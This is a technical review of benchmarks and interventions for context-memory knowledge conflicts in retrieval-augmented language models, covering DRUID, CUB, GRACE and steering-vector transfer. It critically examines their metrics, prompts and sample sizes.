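CounterFact differs greatly from DRUID in every row of the table. ConflictQA is much closer, although its passages contain fewer hedges and have lower perplexity. Language models wrote many of these passages, which probably explains the lower perplexity.

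Some of these differences depend on others. For example, a longer passage has more chances to contain a hedging word. If hedges occurred in DRUID at the same rate per character as in ConflictQA, about 20% of its passages would contain one. In fact, 37% do, so length accounts for only a small part of the gap. CounterFact's perplexity for Llama has a standard deviation of 538, three times the average, so a few very odd sentences must be pulling the average up. A median would describe the typical item better.

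DRUID's figures partly reflect how the team searched. They deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim, because the ranking model otherwise ranked them highly, and this lowers the word overlap. Keeping only the best pages raises it. In DRUID+, a larger collection without human labels that has up to 40 pieces of evidence per claim, the overlap is 58%, compared with 66% in DRUID. Fact-checking sites supply 14% of the evidence in DRUID+ and 41% in DRUID. Retrieved text therefore varies with the search method, so a tester has to compare a synthetic set with the output of a particular search system.

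### How often the evidence contradicts the model

The team asked each model to judge the claim without the evidence, then compared its verdict with the evidence. They counted a conflict when the model answered True but the evidence refuted the claim, or answered False but the evidence supported it. In the main text, they report that Llama's conflict rate was 97.41% on supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.16% on refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.09% on supporting evidence in DRUID. From these rates, they conclude that conflicts are less common in real-world scenarios.

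One of these three figures is for refuting evidence and the other two are for supporting evidence, so they measure different things. The appendix gives both rates for each dataset.

| Dataset | Conflicts on supporting evidence | Conflicts on refuting evidence | Both types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50% |
| ConflictQA | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50% |
| DRUID | 58.09% | 7.10% | 24% |

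For each type of evidence, DRUID's rate falls between those of the two synthetic sets. Its combined rate is lower than their 50%, but that 50% follows from their design. Each synthetic claim has one supporting and one refuting passage, so any verdict of True or False contradicts exactly one of them, whatever the model remembers.

In DRUID, Llama's verdicts contradicted 653 of the 5,490 pieces of evidence, which is 12% of the total and 24% of the pieces that clearly support or refute a claim. Augenstein, a member of the team, later described conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which seems a little strong for 12%.

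The 12% figure also does not estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use, because fact-checkers choose claims that somebody might wrongly believe or doubt, and the team then balanced the verdicts. People who search for opening hours or the capital of France would presumably meet fewer conflicts. It is unclear how many of the 653 cases involve memory. When it was not shown the evidence, Llama answered False for 80% of the pairs whose evidence takes a clear side, and for 58% of the pairs whose evidence supports the claim. A model that tends to reject unfamiliar claims would produce many apparent conflicts even if it remembered nothing about those claims.

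### Scoring movement towards the evidence

A source-following rate records only the final answer. The team wanted a score that also registers smaller changes in probability, so they introduced accumulated context usage, or ACU. A model can answer True, False or None, where None means that it can't tell. Let $p_0(t)$ be the probability of answer $t$ given the claim alone and $p_c(t)$ its probability given the claim and the evidence. The rescaled change is

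$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_c(t) - p_0(t)}{1 - p_0(t)} & \text{if } p_c(t) \ge p_0(t),\\[2ex] \dfrac{p_c(t) - p_0(t)}{p_0(t)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This expresses each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and a rise from 0 to 0.50 both count as 0.5. The score is then

$$\text{ACU} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t} D(t)\,\Delta(t),$$

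where $D(t)$ is 1 for the answer that the evidence calls for and −1 for the other two. ACU runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model moved away from the evidence.

One CounterFact claim is that Airbus produces the Honda SFX. The refuting evidence names Honda as the producer, so the right answer is False. Llama's probabilities changed as follows.

| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | $\Delta$ | $D$ | $D \times \Delta$ |
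|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.64 | 0.37 | −0.27/0.64 = −0.42 | 1 | −0.42 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26/0.84 = 0.31 | −1 | −0.31 |
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −0.73, and dividing by three gives an ACU of −0.24. (Several tables in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* print the sum without dividing by three, so anyone comparing results has to check which scale they are on.)

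Averaged over each dataset, on the scale from −1 to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Dataset | Llama, refuting evidence | Pythia, refuting evidence | Llama, supporting evidence | Pythia, supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| ConflictQA | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DRUID | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The team calls movement away from the evidence "context-repulsion". They often saw it when the evidence in the synthetic sets refuted the claim, but rarely in DRUID. The averages for refuting evidence fit this, since three of the four for the synthetic sets are negative and none of those for DRUID are. But Pythia's average of 0.01 is so close to zero that its probabilities must have moved away from the evidence on many individual pairs. In one pair, the evidence explains that the coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes don't indicate the ingredients.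 When Pythia was given this evidence, the probability it assigned to the claim that they do rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

A negative ACU also does not necessarily mean that a model trusts its memory more. When Llama read the refuting evidence in CounterFact, its False verdicts fell from 9,741 to 7,166 out of 10,000, but its True verdicts also fell, from 259 to 8, with all the movement towards None. An intervention that strengthens reliance on context might fix this by making the model more willing to answer True or False, which has little to do with choosing between sources.

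### Whether naturalness explains the difference

The team concludes that automatically generated contexts inevitably have properties that interfere with studies of how models use context. Their data show that CounterFact and ConflictQA are poor substitutes for DRUID, but it is less clear that artificiality is the reason, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

One such difference is that people judged the stance of every passage in DRUID, whereas the researchers inferred it for the synthetic sets from how those sets were built. One ConflictQA claim is that the Canadian women's field hockey team plays field hockey. The passage labelled as refuting it says that the team "plays football as well", which is compatible with the claim. Another passage, labelled as supporting the claim that Domašov is in the Czech Republic, is about a religious community and doesn't mention Domašov. Both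 come from a selection of low-scoring examples, so they don't show how common such errors are. But a model that answers None to either is reading the passage correctly, and ACU counts that answer as moving away from the evidence.

The difference in task is another possible cause. DRUID asks for a verdict on a claim, while CounterFact originally asked models to complete a sentence. To check whether this matters, the team removed attention heads from Pythia, as Ortu and colleagues had done in an earlier study of CounterFact, and compared the effects in the two formats. The effects were largely the same, which is evidence that a change of format alone does not necessarily stop an intervention from working. However, the test covered one kind of intervention on one model and one dataset, and both versions used the same synthetic facts.

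After the change of format, many items no longer contain the conflict their designers intended. The team used a version of CounterFact designed to contradict Pythia's memory, but when they asked Pythia for verdicts without evidence, it labelled about 60% of the false claims true. Perhaps Pythia can complete the sentence about Hinton's employer from memory but can't use that memory to judge a claim, or perhaps the prompt's worked examples made "True" a more likely answer.

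The prompt could also favour one dataset. The team tried about 21 prompts on 390 DRUID pairs and chose those that made the models use the evidence most. With the chosen prompts, Llama's average ACU over all types of evidence was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. With a prompt that had no worked examples, it was 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on the other two, so the order of the datasets depends on the prompt. The chosen prompts also have Llama judge whether the claim is true when it is given no evidence, but whether the evidence supports the claim when it is given some. Some of the measured change may come from this difference in the question.

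The synthetic and retrieved conflicts also differ in subject and source. The synthetic facts come from Wikidata and cover topics such as jobs and birthplaces, while DRUID covers politics, health, science and borders. Among DRUID's refuting passages, Llama's ACU had a correlation of about 0.6 with whether the passage came from a fact-checking site. Fact-checking articles tend to be assertive and address the claim directly, which the team suggests may be why models follow them. They are also usually published after the claim. DRUID's high score for refuting evidence may therefore depend a good deal on how fact-checkers write, and a search over company documents would not return that kind of writing.

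The correlations for simpler features were mostly weak in DRUID. In ConflictQA, Llama made more use of supporting passages that shared more words with the claim (a correlation of 0.5), but there was no such relationship in DRUID. Longer refuting passages correlated with lower scores in both datasets. The team stresses that none of these correlations identifies a cause. Adding hedges to a synthetic passage until it matches DRUID's average might therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

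A better-controlled experiment would keep DRUID's claims and replace only the evidence, for example with one sentence that affirms or denies the claim. The subject, prompt and task would then stay the same, so any change in ACU would come from the evidence.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) comes closer to this design. It tests how well models follow instructions when a company's search system returns imperfect documents, and compares 27 natural conflicts with 282 synthetic ones inside the same task, using five models. The models recognised the two kinds of conflict about equally often (a difference of 0.038, which could be chance) and followed instructions equally well. *EnterpriseRAG* concludes from this that its synthetic conflicts are as difficult as real ones.

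That is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that synthetic conflicts always behave differently, but it includes only 27 natural cases, and running five models on them does not produce 135 independent cases. The paper also treats differences of up to 0.2 as equivalent, which is generous. On faithfulness, another of its measures, the models scored 0.143 lower on the synthetic conflicts. Neither comparison tests whether an intervention that works on one kind of conflict also works on the other. Hagström and colleagues examined that question by applying several methods to DRUID.

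### A checklist for new synthetic sets

Anyone planning to fit or test an intervention on a new synthetic set can compare it with its intended target in seven steps.

1. **Sample the target.** Run the intended search system on the intended questions and keep everything it returns, including passages that don't answer the question.
2. **Label both sets in the same way.** Give people the same instructions for synthetic and retrieved passages, with "insufficient" as an option. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting evidence but never the correct labels, which came from the source datasets or from people.
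3. **Confirm the conflict for each model.** *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes asking each model every question five times without evidence, so as to use only facts that the model has shown it knows. Report conflict rates separately for supporting and refuting passages, and also as a share of everything retrieved.
4. **Compare the spread of each property as well as its average.** Include length, shared words, hedging and perplexity, and compare passages of similar length before interpreting the other properties. Count how often the passage mentions the memorised answer, as Kortukov and colleagues did.
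5. **Compare the types of conflict.** A set made entirely of falsehoods can't represent a target in which most conflicts are updates.
6. **Run the unmodified model on both sets.** Use the same task, scoring and prompt, then repeat the comparison with a prompt that nobody tuned on either set.
7. **Decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.** Then collect enough natural conflicts to detect it. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 27 conflicts and 2.5 with 400.

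## Testing tuned interventions on more realistic benchmarks

CUB, a benchmark that Hagström and colleagues first posted in May 2025, tests seven interventions on both synthetic and retrieved text. It covers 11 models and three datasets: CounterFact, Natural Questions (NQ) and DRUID. Each dataset has gold contexts, which are relevant and support the correct answer; conflicting contexts, which are relevant but do not support it; and irrelevant contexts, which do not help answer the question.

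Five of the interventions are fine-tuning, prompting, COIECD, and PH3 in its two directions. The sixth, adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD; Kim et al., 2024), mixes the word probabilities with and without the context, using entropy to weight them. In the seventh, multi-agent, one model plays several roles. It first judges whether the passage is relevant and, if it isn't, answers without it. Otherwise it answers from the passage, checks whether the answer is faithful to it, and revises the answer if necessary.

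The 11 models range from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, and six are versions of Qwen2.5. Some interventions need access to a model's internals, so only prompting was tested on all 11.

### What the score rewards

CUB's main measure is binary context utilisation, or BCU. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's answer to item $i$, $t_C$ the answer that the context supports, and $t_M$ the answer that the model gave before it saw any context. Each item scores

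$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the context is gold or conflicting and } \hat{y}_i = t_C,\\ 1 & \text{if the context is irrelevant and } \hat{y}_i = t_M,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and BCU is the average of $b_i$. It is a source-following rate in which the context is the right source when it is relevant and memory is the right source when it isn't. An intervention's net gain is its BCU minus that of the unmodified model.

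BCU is scored without regard to whether an answer is true. With conflicting CounterFact passages, the tuned prompt raised GPT-4.1's BCU from 25.7% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy on the same items from 72.7% to 4.4%, because the passages are false. Whether this is an improvement depends on the prompt's purpose.

Models that behave in opposite ways can also have similar averages over the context types. In CounterFact, the gold passage states a fact that the model has usually memorised. A model that ignores every passage therefore scores about 100% on gold, 0% on conflicting and 100% on irrelevant contexts, an average of 67%. A model that copies from every passage scores 100%, 100% and 0%, also averaging 67%. Two unmodified models come close to these extremes. Command A follows 100% of the conflicting passages and keeps its own answer on 4.1% of the irrelevant ones, while GPT-4.1 mini follows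 2.6% of the conflicting passages and keeps its own answer on 92.4% of the irrelevant ones. Their overall scores are 68.0% and 64.8%.

### Large gains on CounterFact and small ones elsewhere

Hagström and colleagues report that prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 towards context raised scores on conflicting CounterFact passages to nearly 1.0 for models that did not already have a perfect score. They found no comparable gains from the same interventions on NQ or DRUID. The table averages the published changes, in percentage points, over the models tested with each method.

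| Intervention | Models | Conflicting, CounterFact | Conflicting, NQ | Conflicting, DRUID | Irrelevant, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11 | +51 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | +22 | +2 | −19 | +6 |
| PH3 towards context | 6 | +35 | −1 | +8 | −1 |
| PH3 towards memory | 6 | −19 | −9 | −1 | 0 |
| COIECD | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACD | 8 | −36 | −5 | −2 | +17 |
| Multi-agent | 6 | +4 | −8 | 0 | +23 |

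The contrast is clearest for prompting, which gains 51 points on CounterFact and nothing on the other two datasets. The claim about scores near 1.0 also fits prompting best, since every prompted model scored between 92.8% and 100%. It is too strong for the other two methods, since fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 18.0% and PH3 left Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 42.5%.

Hagström and colleagues describe the net gains on NQ and DRUID, averaged over all context types, as close to zero. That is true of most of the methods, but on average fine-tuning loses about 10 points on DRUID, and PH3 towards memory loses about 6 on NQ and 8 on DRUID.

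Part of the gain on CounterFact comes from a weak default prompt, which for most models had no instructions or worked examples, whereas the NQ and DRUID prompts had both. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether some interventions only make up for poor prompting. The prompt search returned the default prompt for three models on NQ and two on DRUID, so the intervention changed nothing in those cases.

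NQ also leaves less room for improvement. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B follows 71.7% of gold NQ passages and 65.6% of conflicting ones. If the first figure is roughly the ceiling for such passages, an intervention that stopped the model from answering from memory instead of the passage would add only about 6 points. On CounterFact, the gap between gold and conflicting passages is 61 points. Averaged over all the models, the gap is 13 points on NQ and 53 on CounterFact. Most failures on conflicting NQ passages are therefore probably failures of reading or answer format, which trust interventions are not designed to fix.

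However, limited room for improvement can't explain every result. GPT-4.1 has a 30-point gap on NQ (84.2% against 54.2%), yet the prompt chosen for it lowered its score on conflicting passages to 49.2%.

### Using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones

An intervention that strengthens reliance on context tends to do so whether or not the context is useful. Using PH3 to favour context raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on conflicting CounterFact passages from 36.0% to 96.3%. On irrelevant passages, such as a sentence about the capital of Jordan before a question about somebody's citizenship, the score fell from 79.0% to 16.7%. The average over the three context types hardly changed, from 70.5% to 70.3%. Removing the heads that carry the memorised answer helps when the passage contains a replacement, but hurts when the passage is irrelevant, because the model should then give the memorised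 answer.

ACD has the opposite effect. With Qwen2.5-32B on NQ, it raised the score on irrelevant passages from 39.7% to 57.6% and lowered the score on conflicting ones from 66.7% to 56.1%.

The multi-agent method can in principle avoid the trade-off because it decides separately for each passage, but it depends on the model's judgement of relevance, which is uneven. The models recognised between 26% and 59% of the irrelevant NQ passages, which come from the same Wikipedia page as the answer. Many models also dismissed false statements as irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted only 11% of the conflicting CounterFact passages as relevant, despite instructions not to judge their accuracy. A developer who wants the model to resist the Denmark report might welcome this result, but it counts as a failure under BCU.

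Hagström and colleagues conclude that no existing method handles both relevant and irrelevant contexts robustly, but their results include an exception on CounterFact, the easiest dataset. GPT-4.1 with its tuned prompt scored 100% on gold passages, 95.6% on conflicting ones and 94.0% on irrelevant ones. So the two goals are compatible, at least where a random fact is easy to tell from a relevant one. No combination of model and method comes close to these scores on NQ. GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent method has the best average there, and it raised the score on irrelevant passages from 52.2% to 76.0% while losing 8.5 points on conflicting ones.

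### Which settings stayed fixed between datasets

CUB mostly compares interventions, including prompts, after retuning them for each dataset. For PH3, Hagström and colleagues ranked the attention heads once per model, on CounterFact data, then used each dataset's development set to choose how many heads to remove and of which type. In GPT-2 XL, the version of PH3 that favours context removes more than 40 heads on CounterFact and two on NQ. The drop in performance between those datasets therefore doesn't show how well the CounterFact setting would work on NQ without retuning.

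If a prompt chosen on NQ brings no improvement on NQ, a prompt chosen on CounterFact is unlikely to do much better there. But the retained gain, which is the frozen improvement divided by the refitted one, isn't useful in this case because its denominator is near zero.

Fine-tuning comes closer to testing a fixed intervention on new benchmarks, because the training data came from four other datasets (SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, AVeriTeC and the static part of DynamicQA). Only DynamicQA supplied false passages. The fine-tuned models gained 22 points on conflicting CounterFact passages and 2 on NQ, but lost 19 on DRUID. No version was refitted to DRUID, so we can't tell how much of that loss better-chosen training data would have prevented.

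COIECD is the other partial exception. When Hagström and colleagues tuned it for the best average BCU, it ended up ignoring the context altogether, since that guarantees a perfect score on irrelevant passages. They therefore tuned it only on gold NQ contexts and used the resulting settings on all three datasets.

That choice changed what the method does. COIECD treats words differently if its detector marks them as conflicting, but with the detector's threshold $\lambda$ at 1, it never marks any. Tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, which amounts to ordinary decoding, and its scores are identical to the unmodified model's on all three datasets. Qwen2.5-1.5B got $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which always puts it halfway between memory and ordinary decoding, and its score on conflicting CounterFact passages fell from 53.1% to about 1%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*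 (2026) classes COIECD among the methods designed to increase use of the context on the assumption that it is trustworthy, but with these settings it suppresses the context. COIECD's average change of roughly zero in the table therefore averages quite different interventions.

### What counts as a conflict in CUB

The conflicting NQ passages in CUB are real Wikipedia paragraphs with a false answer substituted. Dates are replaced with random dates in the same format, and a language model supplies a plausible wrong answer for everything else. In one passage, the filming location of a television series is changed from British Columbia to New York City. Hagström and colleagues read 200 of these items and found 90% adequate. The questions are harder and the passages longer than in CounterFact, but the conflicts are no more natural. The procedure also doesn't remove questions that a model can't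 answer from memory, so some items contain no context-memory conflict.

In 244 cases, about 14%, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading an NQ passage labeled irrelevant. Some of these passages may actually answer the question. Others are only a page heading that happens to match the answer, such as "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon. Under BCU, the switch counts as an error in both cases.

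DRUID uses real evidence, but it labels relevant evidence "conflicting" whenever it does not match the fact-checkers' verdict, regardless of what the model remembers. Since the verdicts are always True, Half True or False, all insufficient evidence gets this label. Before the split into development and test sets, 2,077 of the 2,479 conflicting items (84%) had insufficient evidence, so BCU rewards the answer None for them. One of these items pairs the claim that the HPV vaccine raises the risk of cervical cancer with evidence describing a study of how soon vaccination might eliminate the disease in rich and poor areas.

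A model could score about 84% on the conflicting DRUID items by always declining to give a verdict, and PH3 towards memory seems to have pushed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in that direction. The model's score on these items rose from 57.1% to 81.4%, but its score on gold items, where the evidence settles the matter, fell from 87.8% to 3.1%. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that a method for strengthening memory had made the model follow its context more closely.

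This also weakens the comparison between datasets. To score well on conflicting CounterFact items, a model must repeat a false answer, while on most conflicting DRUID items it must notice that the evidence is inadequate. An intervention can therefore do well on CounterFact and badly on DRUID even if it treats synthetic and natural conflicts the same way. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the conflict type, a tester would have to take the 402 items with clear-cut evidence and score only those that contradict the model's own answer.

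### A score based on 17 items

DRUID contains 83 irrelevant items, and 66 of them went into the development set. That leaves 17 in a test set of 4,302, or 0.4%, so each one accounts for 5.9 percentage points of the score on irrelevant contexts. CUB reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the multi-agent method scored 94.12% on irrelevant DRUID contexts, which is 16 out of 17.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion $\hat{p}$ from a small sample of $n$ items:

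$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat{p} = 16/17$, $n = 17$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 73.0% to 99.0%. (The exact binomial method gives 71.3% to 99.9%.) The method might therefore fail on one irrelevant passage in four, or it might almost never fail.

The small sample affects one of CUB's summaries. Hagström and colleagues list the combinations of model and method that no other combination beats on both faithfulness (the average over gold and conflicting contexts) and robustness (the score on irrelevant contexts). Two combinations are listed for DRUID. The 32B model with the multi-agent method has a faithfulness of 74.3% and a robustness of 16 out of 17, while Qwen2.5-1.5B with COIECD has 46.3% and 17 out of 17. The second is listed only because of one irrelevant context, although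 its faithfulness, measured on more than 4,000 other items, is 28 points lower.

### The share of conflicts in the test data

Yuan and colleagues compared synthetic and realistic conflicts in 2024, when they introduced COIECD. They tested Llama-2-13B on mixtures of conflicting and non-conflicting items in varying proportions. The realistic mixtures drew both kinds of item from NQ, with passages unaltered. The synthetic mixtures used the same non-conflicting items but took their conflicts from Counterfacts, the entity-substitution dataset. As conflicts became more common, the scores of CAD and a simpler form of contrastive decoding rose gradually in the synthetic mixtures but not in the realistic ones.

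The two ends of these series appear in the published results, as percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Decoding method | No conflicts | Only realistic conflicts | Only synthetic conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| CAD | 67.5 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Simpler contrastive decoding | 67.8 | 39.6 | 68.0 |
| COIECD | 72.4 | 39.9 | 68.3 |

With synthetic conflicts, CAD's score rises by only about one point between the first column and the last, but it goes from 5.6 points behind ordinary decoding to 7.1 ahead. With realistic conflicts, it also moves from behind to ahead, but leads by only 2.1 points. Its raw score falls there because realistic conflicts are much harder for every method. CAD therefore helps more as realistic conflicts become more common, but less than the synthetic data would suggest.

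If CAD's gain changes linearly with the share of items that are conflicts, CAD beats ordinary decoding once that share exceeds about 44% in the synthetic case and about 73% in the realistic case. A developer who measured only the synthetic series and expected conflicts in half of all queries would adopt CAD and lose accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues define realistic conflicts loosely, however. They count any item the model answered wrongly without the passage, even if its answer was only a guess. This makes 99% of the NQ items conflicts for OPT-6.7B, which can answer few of the questions without the passage. The comparison between realistic and synthetic conflicts also depends on the model. In FLAN-T5-3B, CAD lowered the score on both, by 5.8 points on realistic conflicts and 6.3 points on synthetic ones.

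### Comparisons from 2026

Later work mostly supports CUB's finding that gains in one condition come with losses in another. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) compared 13 methods on GRACE, a benchmark that pairs each question with different versions of a knowledge graph as context. One version is correct, another lacks a fact needed for the answer, a third replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, and a fourth contains both answers. A method gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero if it declines to answer.

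This scale runs from −100 to 100. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was correct, and between −74 and −57 when it was wrong. Two methods that start from memory avoided most of that loss but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was correct. None of the 13 methods did well on both correct and wrong contexts.

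The results for AdaCAD show how this happens. AdaCAD is a version of CAD that sets its strength for each word according to how far the context has shifted the model's probabilities. A shift can show that the context and the model's memory disagree, but not which is right. When Llama-3.1-8B read wrong contexts, AdaCAD's average strength was nearly the same on questions the model could answer from memory (0.375) as on those it couldn't (0.367). In the 267 cases where the context was wrong and the model knew the answer, the unmodified model gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, CAD 47.9% and AdaCAD 69.7%. All three were right in only 11% to 13% of these cases, so amplifying the context had mostly turned refusals to answer into errors. With correct contexts, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

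Unlike CUB, GRACE scores whether an answer is true. CUB's BCU metric would reward AdaCAD for following a false CounterFact passage, which GRACE would penalise. GRACE's wrong contexts are also synthetic, made by replacing an entity in a graph, so the study supports the trade-off but not the claim that gains shrink on natural text. Pham Van and Tran's own method beat the other 13 at every mixture of correct and wrong contexts, provided that the user told it the true share of correct ones, which few developers know for their own system.

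*Accept or Repair* (2026) tested contrastive decoding at a range of strengths, and no setting removed the trade-off between passages with false answers and ordinary ones. Gains on ordinary passages were small at every setting, and the settings with the largest gains on passages with false answers lowered the scores on ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern at a single setting.

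*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) adds a safeguard to existing decoding methods to keep them from making answers worse when the context adds nothing new. With Llama-3.1-8B on NQ questions, the safeguard improved CAD by 20.0 points on passages that restate what the model knows, 26.6 on distracting passages and 3.6 on helpful ones. *Accept or Repair* traced the guarded method on its own test data and found that no more than 0.5% of decoding steps on any task used CAD's scores. At all other steps, the model answered as it normally would with or without the passage. The safeguard may therefore avoid the trade-off largely by turning CAD off, as tuning did to COIECD in CUB.

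*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* also shows why published scores should be compared with caution. It reports results for CoCoA, another decoding method, with the end-of-text token allowed and with it blocked. On distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.6% with the token allowed and 17.6% with it blocked. This implementation detail changed the score by 47 points, which is more than most of the effects in this literature.

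Averages such as CUB's can also hide how many answers an intervention changes. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, split each change in accuracy into its parts:

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} + \text{share corrected} - \text{share broken}.$$

Researchers inserted extra text into contexts, ranging from blank space to explanations by a stronger model, and tested seven models on medical questions, general knowledge and DRUID. They wanted to improve how models use context in general, not to control how they handle conflicts. Blank space alone raised OLMo-1B's accuracy on the medical questions from 21.2% to 24.7%, as 18.8% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 15.3% changed from right to wrong.

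A gain like this recurs on every run, so ordinary significance tests do not expose it. Yu and colleagues measure how far each insertion moves the model towards or away from the correct answer, then randomly reassign the directions of these movements 1,000 times while keeping their sizes. An intervention passes if it corrects more wrong answers than the random versions do without also making more right answers wrong. Explanations from the stronger model raised Gemma-4B's accuracy on the medical questions by 9.3 points but still failed, because they made too many right answers wrong. CUB does not report how many answers each intervention corrected or made wrong, so a net gain near zero could mean that the intervention left most answers unchanged or that it changed many in both directions.

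## Testing whether one steering direction works across kinds of conflict

CUB retuned most of its interventions for each dataset, which leaves open whether an intervention tuned on one kind of conflict works on another. Lou and colleagues tested this by fitting a steering direction on the swapped passages of NQ-Swap and applying it, without refitting, to four other conflict datasets and seven more complex tasks. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that one direction can work across kinds of conflict, although nearly all of the conflicts they used are synthetic.

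### Fitting the direction and checking what it represents

Lou and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they used NQ-Swap to compute the steering direction, which is a difference between average activations, and to choose the layer and strength. They chose separate strengths for steering towards memory and towards context.

The place where the vector enters the model also matters. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and Lou and colleagues add the vector after both. In Gemma, this raised the share of memorised answers on NQ-Swap from 32.8% to 80.9%. When they added it between the two steps instead and retuned the strength, the share was only 33.8%. In Mistral, however, adding it between the steps worked better for steering towards context (71.1%, against 60.2% when added after both). They used one position for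 all four models rather than choosing the best one for each.

To check that the effect did not come from adding just any vector, Lou and colleagues also steered with a direction from a random split of the data, at the same strength as the real one. On NQ-Swap, the random direction left Llama's share of memorised answers at about 32%, close to the 33.7% without steering, while the real direction raised it to 56.8%. This control may be weak, because the difference between the averages of two random groups of prompts is close to zero. Unless they lengthened the random vector to match the real one, adding it at the same strength would barely have changed the activations.

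The directions fitted on passages that agree with the model's memory, or on irrelevant passages, are more informative controls. The table shows how much of the conflict direction's gain each reproduced in Llama. One of the datasets, MemoTrap, contains no passages. Each prompt is an instruction to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". The memorised ending counts as the memory answer, and the requested word counts as the context answer.

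| Dataset | Towards memory: agreeing passage | Towards memory: irrelevant passage | Towards context: agreeing passage | Towards context: irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 80% | 82% | 18% | 10% |
| MacNoise | 77% | 58% | 22% | 39% |
| MemoTrap | 27% | 48% | 74% | 65% |
| CounterFact | 55% | 71% | below zero | below zero |

A direction fitted on irrelevant passages produces about half to four fifths of the gain from steering towards memory. Much of that gain therefore probably comes from making the model ignore the passage, regardless of its content. Steering towards context depends more on fitting the direction to real disagreement between the passage and the model's memory, except on MemoTrap.

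### Transfer to four synthetic datasets

The next table gives the main transfer results for Llama. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the intended source's answer before and after steering. The last two show its accuracy after steering when no passage contradicted the model. Without steering, that accuracy is 100% because Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They don't name the model for the last two columns, but it is presumably also Llama.

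| Dataset | Memorised answer, steering towards memory | Context's answer, steering towards context | No conflict, steering towards memory | No conflict, steering towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% | 88.8% | 91.7% |

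Every rate moved the intended way, as it did in the other three models, so all 32 combinations of model, dataset and direction show a gain. This would be hard to explain if the steering direction only encoded some quirk of NQ-Swap. But the gains vary widely, and the datasets that benefit most differ between models, so a developer who knew only the NQ-Swap result could have predicted the sign of these changes but not their size. On CounterFact, steering towards memory added 3.2 points in Llama and 28.8 in Gemma. On ParaConflict, it added 68.1 points in Llama and 18.0 in Mistral.

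Lou and colleagues also tested transfer within datasets. They fitted directions on ParaConflict's one-sentence falsehoods and applied them to its paragraph-length ones. In most subject categories, the model relied more on the intended source. This is encouraging because Li and colleagues had found attention heads whose effect reversed between those two forms. In CounterFact, directions fitted on one type of fact, such as a person's religion, also affected other types, such as the sport an athlete plays.

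Steering towards memory can lose more accuracy on questions without a conflict than it gains on questions with one. On MacNoise, it gained Llama 13.8 points on conflicts and lost 19.2 points on questions without one. If both figures come from the same setting, steering raises overall accuracy only when more than 58% of the questions involve a false passage. The threshold is 78% on CounterFact and 3% on ParaConflict. Steering towards memory would not be expected to lower accuracy when there is no conflict, since the memorised answer is correct and no passage contradicts it, so the vector must be disturbing something besides the choice of source.

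Steering does not change some answers. One swapped passage places George V Coast in Africa, although the coast is in Antarctica. Llama answered Africa without steering and at every steering strength reported, up to 3.0. At 3.0, it added that the coast is "a region of great scientific interest".

### Why the published figures disagree

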